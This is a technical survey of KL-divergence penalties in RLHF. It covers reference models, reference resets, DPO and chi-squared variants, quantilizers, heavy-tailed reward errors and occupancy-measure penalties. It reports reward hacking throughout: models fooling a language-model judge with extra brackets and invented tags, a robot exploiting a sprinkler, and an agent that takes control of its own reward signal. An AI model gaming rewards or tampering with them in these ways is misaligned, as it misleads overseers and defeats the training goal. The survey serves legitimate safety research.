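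R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where x is the prompt, y is the response and π_ref is the reference model. In two of the tasks, people judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vividly descriptive. The researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they trained a model for positive sentiment without the penalty, it produced exclamation marks and disconnected words such as "easily" and "instantly".

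Runs with the same β sometimes ended at very different distances from the reference. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target KL and adjusted β by up to 2% at a time, raising it when the KL was above the target and lowering it when the KL was below. The target was 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 for descriptive text. (A nat is the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural.)

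*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) started from a model already trained to write summaries and also used it as the reference. People preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries. The researchers also varied β to test how strongly they could optimize against an earlier version of their reward model. A little optimization improved the summaries, but more made them worse, and eventually people liked the summaries that the reward model scored higher less than those it scored lower.

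### The objective and its solution

For a single prompt, RLHF maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where the sums run over all possible responses. Lambert derives the best policy in a few steps. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) )

The denominator is not a probability distribution, because its values do not add up to one. Dividing by their sum, Z, gives one:

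π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π\*)

Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π\*.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses:

| Response | Reward | Reference | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 | Best policy, β = 0.25 |
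|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60% | 28% | 7% | 0.2% |
| B | 1 | 30% | 38% | 27% | 5% |
| C | 2 | 10% | 34% | 66% | 95% |

The reference still matters at β = 1, where B remains more likely than C despite having a lower reward. At β = 0.25, the reward almost entirely determines the probabilities.

Training only approximates this solution. In an experiment with a known reward function, Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the best possible reward. Their model was well short of it after two million training texts, but more training closed most of the gap.

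### The penalty as Bayesian updating

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, a 2022 paper by Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley, argues for the claim in its title (listed among the contributions of Korbak 2024: *Aligning language models with human preferences*). Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the results to add up to one. The formula for π\* does the same, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood.

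On this reading, the reference both restrains the optimizer and serves as a prior, containing what the model already knows about plausible text. The reward is new evidence about which texts people want, and β determines how much weight that evidence gets. As β approaches zero, the evidence overwhelms the prior, and the model gives only its highest-scoring response to each prompt. The objective itself then leads to a loss of variety, even when training works correctly.

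The comparison does not make the evidence more reliable. If the reward model scores a bad response 2 points too high and β is 0.5, the update multiplies that response's odds by e⁴, or about 55, just as it would if the extra points were correct.

### Computing the penalty token by token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log ratio for the response is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. To compute this sum, a program samples a response from the new model, looks up the probability each model gives to every token, and adds up the differences in log probability.

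Suppose the new model gives the three tokens of a short response probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, and the reference gives them 0.25, 0.9 and 0.5. The log ratios are 0.69, 0 and −0.22, which add up to 0.47. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.047. The total for a single response can be negative, which turns the penalty into a small bonus, but the average over all responses cannot be negative.

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) note in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that the KL divergence between two models' whole responses equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token, as long as later tokens count as much as earlier ones. The objective is therefore the same whether one treats the response as a single action or a series of actions.

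The total KL divergence matters because the reward model scores the whole response. Even 0.02 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 500 tokens. Ziegler and colleagues allowed the same total for continuations of only 24 tokens, or about 0.42 nats per token. For summaries of Reddit posts, they set β to 0.03, so one extra point of reward could offset about 33 nats. Spread evenly over a 75-token summary, this would allow each token to be about 1.6 times as likely as under the reference, and the whole summary about 300 trillion times as likely.

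The way a program applies the penalty also affects its strength. PPO, the algorithm in most early RLHF work, usually subtracts the log ratio from the reward. GRPO, a later algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, instead adds a separate term to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes:

k₃ = π_ref/π − 1 − ln( π_ref/π )

The average of k₃ over the new model's responses is the KL divergence, at least when the two models can produce the same responses. But *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a good estimate of KL can be a poor training signal. Subtracting the log ratio from the reward pulls a response's probability back with a force proportional to ln(π/π_ref), while k₃ pulls with a force proportional to 1 − π_ref/π, so two programs with the same β can restrain a model very differently. If a response becomes 100 times as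 likely as under the reference, the two forces are 4.6 and 0.99, and the force from k₃ can never exceed 1 however likely the response becomes. If a response becomes a hundredth as likely, the forces in the other direction are 4.6 and 99.

### Preserving abilities and limiting exploitation

Researchers give two main reasons for the penalty. It preserves the language model's fluency and abilities, and it keeps the model's responses within the range that the reward model can judge. An accident in Ziegler and colleagues' work shows that a penalty can preserve fluency without keeping the model's behavior acceptable. A bug reversed the sign of the reward but left the model under pressure to write natural text. Because people had given very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, the model soon produced only fluent, sexually explicit text, whatever the prompt.

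Divergence from the original model is a useful warning sign that a model is losing abilities. Lambert describes a 2026 study by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which KL measured on the new task's prompts closely tracked how much a model forgot about earlier tasks (R² = 0.96). The study measured KL(original‖new). The usual penalty is KL(new‖original), which is less sensitive to the loss of old behavior and so is not an ideal measure of forgetting. Developers can also protect abilities directly by mixing ordinary text prediction into the training, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

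To limit exploitation of the reward model, developers can collect new comparisons as the language model changes and train the reward model on the kinds of responses it now has to score. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarization tasks, people clearly preferred models trained this way to models whose reward model was trained only on the original model's responses.

Neither fresh comparisons nor a KL penalty corrects mistakes in the human judgments. The summarization models learned to copy whole sentences, in 71% of cases for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, but people also preferred these summaries to human-written ones. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some of these people had only been checking whether the text was copied.

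### True reward and distance from the reference

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied reward model exploitation in a controlled setting. Because asking people to judge every stage of training is expensive, they used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. They trained proxy reward models on its preferences and optimized language models against those proxies. As the language models' KL divergence from their starting point grew, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

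Gao, Schulman and Hilton also found that the KL penalty acted much like early stopping. At a given KL distance from the reference model, a penalized model had a higher proxy reward than an unpenalized one but about the same gold reward. In their setup, a developer could have reached about the same gold reward by training without the penalty and stopping sooner. They tested only particular models and settings, and the result does not rule out benefits to abilities that the gold reward did not measure.

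Newer experiments show that distance from the reference model does not alone determine quality. Wang and colleagues trained a small language model on conversations, without a KL penalty, and evaluated it with a separate gold reward model.

| Method | Highest gold reward | Proxy reward at that point | KL at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |

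Their method gives a bonus to responses that have a high proxy reward but that the model rarely produces, and allows for larger reward errors as the KL grows. It did better than GRPO at a smaller distance from the reference model. The two methods' performance also peaked at different distances, so a KL limit that suits one training method may stop another too early or too late.

### The frozen reference and the previous version

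PPO limits the size of each step, while the KL penalty limits the total distance from the frozen reference model. In RLHF, PPO's step limit removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion, such as 20%, from its value under the version of the model that generated the latest training responses. Twenty steps that each raise a token's probability by 10% would all stay within that limit, but together they would multiply the probability by about 6.7.

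Brown and colleagues write both restraints as KL penalties in one objective, each with its own strength. An early form of one of the algorithms that Jaques and colleagues adapted compared the agent only with its previous version, which did not preserve what the original model had learned.

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that the two restraints increasingly conflict. Late in training, the model must stay near both its original and its current version, even though these are now far apart. They propose a single reference between the two:

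π_ref ∝ π₀^α · π_t^(1−α)

where π₀ is the original model, π_t is the current one and α is between 0 and 1. If the original chooses one of two responses 1% of the time, the current model chooses it 25% of the time and α is 0.5, the combined reference chooses it about 5.5% of the time.

Another language model, judging helpfulness, preferred standard PPO's responses to the original model's 81% of the time. This rose to 88% with the combined reference and 90% with PPO's step limit as well. The new versions also earned more reward at the same KL from the original. But the combined reference moves as the model changes. Once the model stops changing, the penalty for diverging from the current version is zero, and the remaining penalty for diverging from the original has a strength of only αβ.

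### Resetting the reference

A developer can also replace the reference with the current model from time to time and continue training. This is a reference reset. The formula for π\* shows what it should do if training reaches the best policy each time. After the first round, the policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). The second round starts from that policy and multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After k rounds, the result is

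π_k ∝ π_ref · exp( k · r/β ) = π_ref · exp( r / (β/k) )

This is the best policy for the original reference with a penalty of β/k. For example, two rounds with β = 1 give exactly the probabilities in the β = 0.5 column of the earlier table. In Bayesian terms, the second round updates on the same evidence again. With enough resets, the penalty no longer effectively limits the total distance from the original reference.

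In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) give this argument and then show that it does not describe actual training very well. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and judged the summaries with a gold reward model. The table shows how often it scored a model's summaries above human-written ones.

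| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the smaller Pythia model, no fixed value of β did as well as resets. One comparison was between β = 0.3 with a reset every 200 steps and β = 0.06 without resets. After about 1,200 steps the proxy rewards were similar, as the formula predicts, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. Gradually lowering β while keeping the reference fixed helped, but less than resetting.

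Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path that training takes. A proxy reward may have sharp peaks, where a small change such as unusual formatting greatly raises the score. If real quality changes more gradually, such a peak is probably an error. The gradient, which measures how steeply the reward changes as the model's parameters change, jumped after each reset and shrank once the reward had leveled off. As it shrank, the reward model's predictions became more accurate for the responses the language model was giving. Each new round therefore started in a region where the proxy was more trustworthy. The formula for k rounds leaves out the path because it assumes perfect optimization.

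The mathematical part of this explanation assumes continuous actions, but text is discrete. The benefit of resetting the reference model depends on the task. In experiments that trained three Qwen models to follow general instructions, resets did slightly better than a fixed reference for the smallest model and worse for the other two. Penalizing large gradients directly, without a reference model, gave the best results for all three. Resets also take many more training steps.

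### Trust-region alignment

Moving references have also been tried in methods that learn from a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which rearranges the formula for π\* to express the reward in terms of the two models:

r(y) = β · ln( π\*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · ln Z

Z is the same for two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels out of the difference between their rewards. DPO can therefore train the language model directly to give the preferred response a higher implied reward.

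Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, observe that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, which leaves more probability for responses outside the data. They suspect that the training signal becomes too weak to reverse this, and that updating the reference restores the signal. Their trust-region methods either move the reference's parameters partway toward the current model's at every step or replace the reference with a copy of the current model after a set number of steps.

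With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the blended version raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate on a test of general instructions from 18.2% to 27.3%, and the copying version raised it to 27.7%. In tests on dialogue, the trust-region methods scored higher than the originals at the same large KL, and lowering β with a fixed reference did not match them. GPT-4 judged the results, so they are evidence about that model's preferences more than about people's.

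The reference can also move too fast. In a summarization test, a version of DPO that blended 80% of the current model into the reference at every step lost to ordinary DPO 75% of the time, although the same rate worked well for Llama 3. Ackermann and colleagues found little benefit from resetting the reference in DPO. Two of their four models got slightly worse and two got slightly better. They suggest that resets help mainly by avoiding sharp peaks in a reward model, and DPO has no reward model.

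### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Most RLHF implementations still use the KL penalty, but practice is more divided in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests. Liu and colleagues report that DAPO, a training method for such tasks, drops the penalty to improve performance. Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo also dropped it, to allow larger departures from the starting model, while the developers of Kimi kept it for stability. ProRL keeps the penalty too but periodically resets the reference model so that the trained model can keep improving during long runs.

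The case for dropping the penalty is that a checker stays accurate as the model moves away from its starting point, because a correct answer is correct however unusual the reasoning behind it. There is therefore less exploitation to prevent. The penalty can also hold back the changes that matter most. In an arithmetic task in *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025), success depended on a few critical tokens. With the standard penalty, the model's chance of getting them right often fell back to its starting level, while a modified penalty that allowed more freedom on these tokens led to much better results.

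In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, results depended heavily on the source of the reward. They trained models on school mathematics problems and measured the share of correct answers. During training, a program checked the answers in half of the runs, and a small language model judged them in the other half.

| Reward during training | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
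|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When a program checked the solutions, the KL penalty reduced accuracy for the smaller model and made almost no difference for the larger one. When a language model judged them, the larger model almost stopped solving problems if it was trained without any penalty, and models learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The researchers did not tune β for these runs, so a weaker penalty might have reduced accuracy less when a program checked the solutions.

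Checkable rewards can still go wrong. Developers often add points for correct formatting, and the smaller model trained without a KL penalty focused too much on earning them. On a harder set of mathematics problems, a model trained without the penalty got slightly worse at the hardest questions after the first 250 steps. The answer checker was accurate, but the model could raise its average score by concentrating on easier questions.

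Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argue that even without the penalty, a model learning from its own responses tends to find a solution close to where it started, because it can only reinforce things it already does. This may explain why such models forget less than models trained on examples from other sources. Learning from its own responses is not enough to keep a model from exploitation, though, since the model whose accuracy fell to 1.9% was also trained this way.

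## Why a small divergence can permit a large change

Suppose a robot vacuum's reference policy sends it over the edge of the stairs on one trip in a million, and a new policy does so on 5% of trips. If nothing else changes,

KL = 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.000001) + 0.95 · ln(0.95/0.999999) ≈ 0.541 − 0.049 ≈ 0.49

χ² = 0.05 · (0.05/0.000001) + 0.95 · (0.95/0.999999) − 1 ≈ 2,500

A divergence of 0.49 nats is very small by the standards of RLHF. Ziegler and colleagues' budget of 10 nats would let the robot fall on about 76% of its trips. A fall has become 50,000 times as likely, but the natural logarithm of 50,000 is only 10.8, and the divergence weights that figure by the new probability of a fall, which is one in twenty. The expected damage from falls, however, rises by the full factor of 50,000.

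A policy can change in this way while its KL stays small, but a small KL doesn't show that it has. The risk is greatest when the rare outcome has a high proxy reward, because training then pushes the policy toward it.

### Quantilizers

One remedy is to cap the probability ratio itself. *Quantilizers* (2016), by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes an agent that does this. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer ranks the actions in a reference distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The reference might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. With q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the reference, and as q shrinks it behaves more like a maximizer.

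If γ(a) is the reference's probability for action a, the quantilizer's probability is at most γ(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, it follows that

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a) · c(a)

where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability. The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the reference's, or 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. The designer doesn't need to know what the cost is. An AI told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash that its utility function ignores, but if the reference's actions rarely cause crashes, the quantilizer's rarely will either.

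With q = 0.01, the robot would fall down the stairs on at most one trip in 10,000, however high the proxy reward for falling. Every action the quantilizer can choose is 100 times as likely as under the reference, so the quantilizer's KL divergence from the reference is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. That is more than nine times the KL divergence of the policy that falls on 5% of trips. A KL limit of 4.6 nats, with no cap on the probability ratio, would permit falls on about 38% of trips.

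MIRI notes that quantilization is optimal among strategies that limit the cost in this way. When the ratio is capped, an agent does best by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

The guarantee depends on how safe the reference is. If the reference causes a disaster 1% of the time, a bound of 100 times that rate guarantees nothing. The cap also weakens when the agent makes many decisions. Ten successive decisions, each with q = 0.1, could make a harmful sequence 10 billion times as likely as under the reference. A designer can avoid this by applying q to complete plans, but the agent must then choose at random among the top 10% of plans, many of which may be mediocre. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to sequential decisions by adding a penalty term to the reward. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so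 computing such a policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

Random choice can help even without a trusted policy. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent that sees false rewards in some states. Suppose 100 states appear to give a reward of at least 0.9, but five of them really give none. An agent that picks one of the 100 at random receives at least 0.855 on average, while a maximizer may settle in one of the five and receive nothing. According to the paper, the bound can be much weaker if the agent cannot stay in one state and has to spend most of its time traveling between good ones.

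### Heavy-tailed errors

How much an optimizer can gain from rare outcomes depends on how extreme the reward errors are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Stock-market returns are an example.

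Their main theorem states that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, a policy can have an average proxy reward as high as one likes while its KL divergence from the reference stays arbitrarily close to zero. One can construct such a policy by choosing a very high score t and raising the probability of exceeding it to c/t. The average score then rises by roughly c or more, because scores above t now occur a fraction c/t of the time. The table shows the KL divergence this requires for a gain of about 10 points or more, first for a heavy tail, where the reference exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and then for a light one, where the probability is e⁻ᵗ.

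| Score t | New probability of exceeding t | KL, heavy tail | χ², heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 10,000 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100 million | 10.0 |

In the last row, 99.999% of the responses come from almost the same distribution as before. If the extreme scores are errors, the average true reward has hardly changed, although the average proxy reward has risen by at least 10 points. With a light tail, the same gain always requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for light-tailed rewards, a limit on KL also limits the gain in average reward.

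The chi-squared column moves in the opposite direction, so a limit on chi-squared would rule out these policies. This protection works only if the error has finite variance. With a still heavier tail of 1/t^1.5, chi-squared would also fall, from about 10 at t = 100 to 0.1 at t = 1,000,000.

A quantilizer can fail in the same way. Kwa and colleagues also analyze an agent that picks at random among responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which is what a quantilizer does. If the errors are independent of the true reward and have a much heavier tail, the average true reward of the selected responses returns to the reference's average as the threshold rises. Almost every response above a very high threshold is there because of an error. The quantilizer's cap on expected costs still holds, but the extra risk no longer brings any gain in true reward.

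The researchers tested whether real reward models have heavy tails, using one model with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores for the Llama texts and the smaller model's scores for random tokens looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens had heavy tails.

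They also searched for the token sequences that Starling would score highest. The best one was so unlikely under the Llama model that using it 1% of the time would have produced a large KL divergence, 13.35 nats, while raising average reward by less than 0.03 points. But the search covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it could have missed worse scoring errors.

Light-tailed error is not enough to make optimization safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without limit. But in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments the gold reward eventually fell, probably because errors are not independent of quality. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly but makes large errors, in both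 directions, on mediocre ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, but mediocre responses get almost all of the highest scores.

A designer can prevent the extreme result by capping the reward. This works for many games, but a trading agent with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one. Kwa and colleagues also stress that their theorem shows only that bad low-KL policies exist, not that training will find them.

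### Chi-squared and the accuracy of a reward model

Chi-squared indicates how far a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. Suppose a reward model's root-mean-square error is 0.01 on the reference's behavior. All of this could come from an error of 10 points on the outcome that occurs one time in a million, since √(0.000001 · 10²) = 0.01. A policy that produces this outcome 5% of the time then has an average error of 0.5, which is 50 times as large. In general,

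average error under the new policy ≤ √(1 + χ²) · root-mean-square error under the reference

The square root of χ² = 2,500 is about 50, so the example reaches the limit. No similar bound holds for KL. A KL of 0.49 nats can accompany an error 50 times as large, or thousands of times as large if the outcome is rarer.

Huang and colleagues use this property to design a variant of DPO for learning from a fixed set of comparisons. DPO calculates the reward that a language model implies from the logarithm of the ratio z between the new and reference probabilities. Their method, χPO, replaces ln z with

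φ(z) = z + ln z

The z comes from a chi-squared penalty and the logarithm from a KL penalty. χPO includes the KL penalty because, under chi-squared alone, the best policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the rearrangement behind DPO then no longer works. χPO also clips very large differences between implied rewards.

The change greatly affects how likely the best policy can make any one response. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the ratio can reach about e^(R/β) under a KL penalty but only about 1 + R/β under χPO, ignoring constant factors. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 22,026 and 11. With β = 0.05, they are about 485 million and 21.

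Huang and colleagues prove that χPO's shortfall compared with any chosen policy grows with √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons in the data and C is 1 + χ² for the chosen policy. Matching the policy that produces the one-in-a-million outcome 5% of the time would take about 2,500 times as many comparisons as matching the reference. DPO's guarantees depend instead on the worst-covered policy the model could learn, even when the data cover a good policy well. In one problem they constructed, χPO's error shrinks as 1/√n and DPO's only as 1/log n, whatever the value of β. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data with χPO, while with DPO it takes the square of the original amount, for example a million comparisons instead of a thousand.

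They tested both methods on summaries of Reddit posts:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The top row shows the usual settings for DPO, where the difference is smaller than the margin of error. χPO's advantage in this test is mostly at poor settings. Users still have to choose β, and the theoretically best value depends on how well the data cover the best policy, which nobody knows in advance.

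### Similar actions, different states

The reference policy also helps determine what counts as reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues define a reasonable proxy as one whose correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The definition excludes proxies that were poor from the start, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. It also excludes optimized policies that are disappointing but still better than the base policy.

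From this definition they derive a lower bound on the change in true reward. Let G be the gain in true reward over the base policy, and G̃ the gain in proxy reward, each divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. Then

G ≥ (1/r) · ( G̃ − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) )

where χ² is the divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. The bound applies only if the new policy avoids everything that the base policy never does.

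The quantity under the square root reflects how much of the proxy gain could be spurious. The part of the proxy unrelated to the true reward has variance 1 − r² under the base policy, so a perfect proxy, with r = 1, needs no penalty. Otherwise, a new policy can raise its proxy reward by spending more time where this part is high, but only by departing from the base policy's occupancy measure, and the chi-squared divergence limits the increase.

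Suppose r = 0.8, the proxy reward has risen by one standard deviation, and χ² is 1.25. The spurious gain is at most √(0.36 · 1.25) ≈ 0.67, so the true reward has risen by at least (1 − 0.67)/0.8 ≈ 0.41 standard deviations. If χ² were 4, the bound would be −0.25, so the new policy could be worse than the old one.

For a given divergence, the highest value the bound can take falls as the correlation r falls, because the subtracted term grows and outweighs the increase in 1/r. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that in some environments the bound never rises above zero, even though a better policy exists. An agent that maximized the bound would then stay with the base policy, which is safe but no improvement.

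The chi-squared divergence between action probabilities would not give this guarantee, because small changes in those probabilities can add up to large changes in how much time the robot spends in each state. Suppose that at each step in the hall, the base policy has a 1% chance of sending the robot down a ramp to a basement it cannot leave. With γ = 0.99, the robot spends about 50% of its discounted time in the basement. If the new policy raises the chance to 2%, the KL divergence between the action probabilities in the hall is only 0.004 nats, but the share of discounted time in the basement rises to 66%. With γ = 0.999 and chances of 0.1% and 0.2%, the KL divergence falls to 0.0004 nats, while the shares stay almost the same.

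Laidlaw and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that the failure can occur with any penalty in a broad family of divergences between action probabilities, including KL and chi-squared. However strong the penalty, there is an environment in which a policy improves the penalized objective but lowers the true reward. In their glucose simulator, for example, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step can lead to blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

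### Five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments where ordinary training leads to reward hacking. Besides the traffic simulator, they used:

- **Pandemic:** the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political cost.
- **Glucose:** the policy gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and the proxy emphasizes the price of insulin over health.
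- **RLHF:** a small reward model is the proxy, and a larger one stands in for the true reward.
- **Tomatoes:** a robot waters tomatoes in a gridworld, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

An occupancy penalty is harder to compute than an action penalty, because no formula gives the occupancy measure directly. The researchers trained another network, a discriminator, to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. If the discriminator's output implies that a state and action are ten times as likely to come from the new policy as from the base policy, the estimated occupancy ratio is 10.

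The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands. Higher numbers are better, so negative numbers are better when they are closer to zero.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Action KL | Action χ² | Occupancy KL | Occupancy χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
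| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Same as action KL | Same as action χ² |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

In the glucose simulator, almost all of the improvement comes from comparing occupancy measures instead of actions. This change alone raises the KL result from −73.4 to −48.9, and replacing KL with chi-squared adds a further 1.3. The choice of divergence matters more in the tomato environment.

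Chi-squared was not always better than KL. The researchers also tried penalties that compare only states, not actions. In the pandemic simulator, the state-only KL penalty scored −10.24, better than any chi-squared penalty. In the traffic simulator, the state-only chi-squared penalty scored −2.18, barely above the base policy.

The table shows each penalty at its best strength, which the researchers chose by measuring the true reward. A designer normally cannot measure the true reward, so it matters that occupancy penalties and chi-squared also worked over a wider range of strengths.

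In ordinary RLHF, measuring divergence over actions gives the same result as measuring it over occupancy measures. The model receives a prompt it didn't choose, writes one response, and the episode ends, so it cannot influence which states it reaches. For KL, the two results also match when each token counts as a separate action, because every sequence of tokens leads to its own state. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the results to differ once developers train models on long conversations or with tools. A user's reply or a changed file can then lead to situations that the reference model rarely encounters, even if each of the new model's actions is fairly ordinary.

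### Planning for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, look for the policy that does best under the worst reward function that still has correlation r with the proxy. They solve for this worst reward exactly and obtain the bound

G ≥ r · G̃ − √(1 − r²) · √( χ² − G̃² )

The bound subtracts G̃² because any policy that raises the proxy reward by G̃ has to diverge from the base policy by at least G̃². Only the remaining divergence can lower the true reward. In the example above, with r = 0.8, G̃ = 1 and χ² = 1.25, the guaranteed improvement rises from 0.41 to 0.50 standard deviations.

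The researchers also found that the earlier method trained its discriminator too little. The discriminator therefore underestimated some large ratios, and the policy still visited states and actions that the base policy never did. Training the discriminator for longer reduced these visits and improved the worst-case reward, even without the new objective. Adding the new objective improved the worst-case reward further, while the ordinary true reward remained competitive.

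Liu, Sun and Zheng had to exclude trajectories with states and actions missing from the base policy when they calculated the worst-case reward, because the worst reward there could be arbitrarily low. They found no such trajectories in two environments, but acknowledge that the discriminator may have missed them. There is also no principled way to choose r when the true reward is unknown. They tried several values and used between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on the environment.

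### An imitator as the reference

All of these limits concern distance from the reference. In RLHF, the reference is a language model that learned to imitate human writing, and keeping a policy close to that model does not guarantee keeping it close to the people the model imitates.

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) starts with a simple case. Suppose a person never squeezes past the vase, an imitator does so 1% of the time, and the new policy copies the imitator exactly. Then KL(new‖imitator) is zero and KL(person‖imitator) is about 0.01, but KL(new‖person) is infinite. Training an imitator reduces KL(person‖imitator), which only lightly penalizes the imitator for occasionally doing things the person never does.

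Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of a person's behavior. It gives shorter programs more initial weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of length, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes the person. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take any program that has predicted the person's actions well so far.
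2. There is a variant that makes the same predictions until some new event happens, and from then on chooses actions that earn nearly the maximum reward.
3. The variant is longer only by the code needed to recognize the event, calculate the reward and search for a good policy. If this takes Δ extra bits, the variant starts with at least 2^−Δ times the original program's weight.
4. Until the event happens, both programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can reduce the variant's weight relative to the original's.
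5. When the event happens, the variants together still have at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives at least that much probability to the high-reward behavior.
6. An agent that adopts this behavior has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats, however long it continues.

If Δ were 20 bits, for instance, the agent could switch permanently to maximizing its reward with a divergence of about 14 nats, even if the person would never have behaved that way. The theorem matters for safety if pursuing near-maximal reward is dangerous, for example because the agent can get it only by taking control of its own reward signal.

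More training data barely helps, because simple unprecedented events become harder to find only very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

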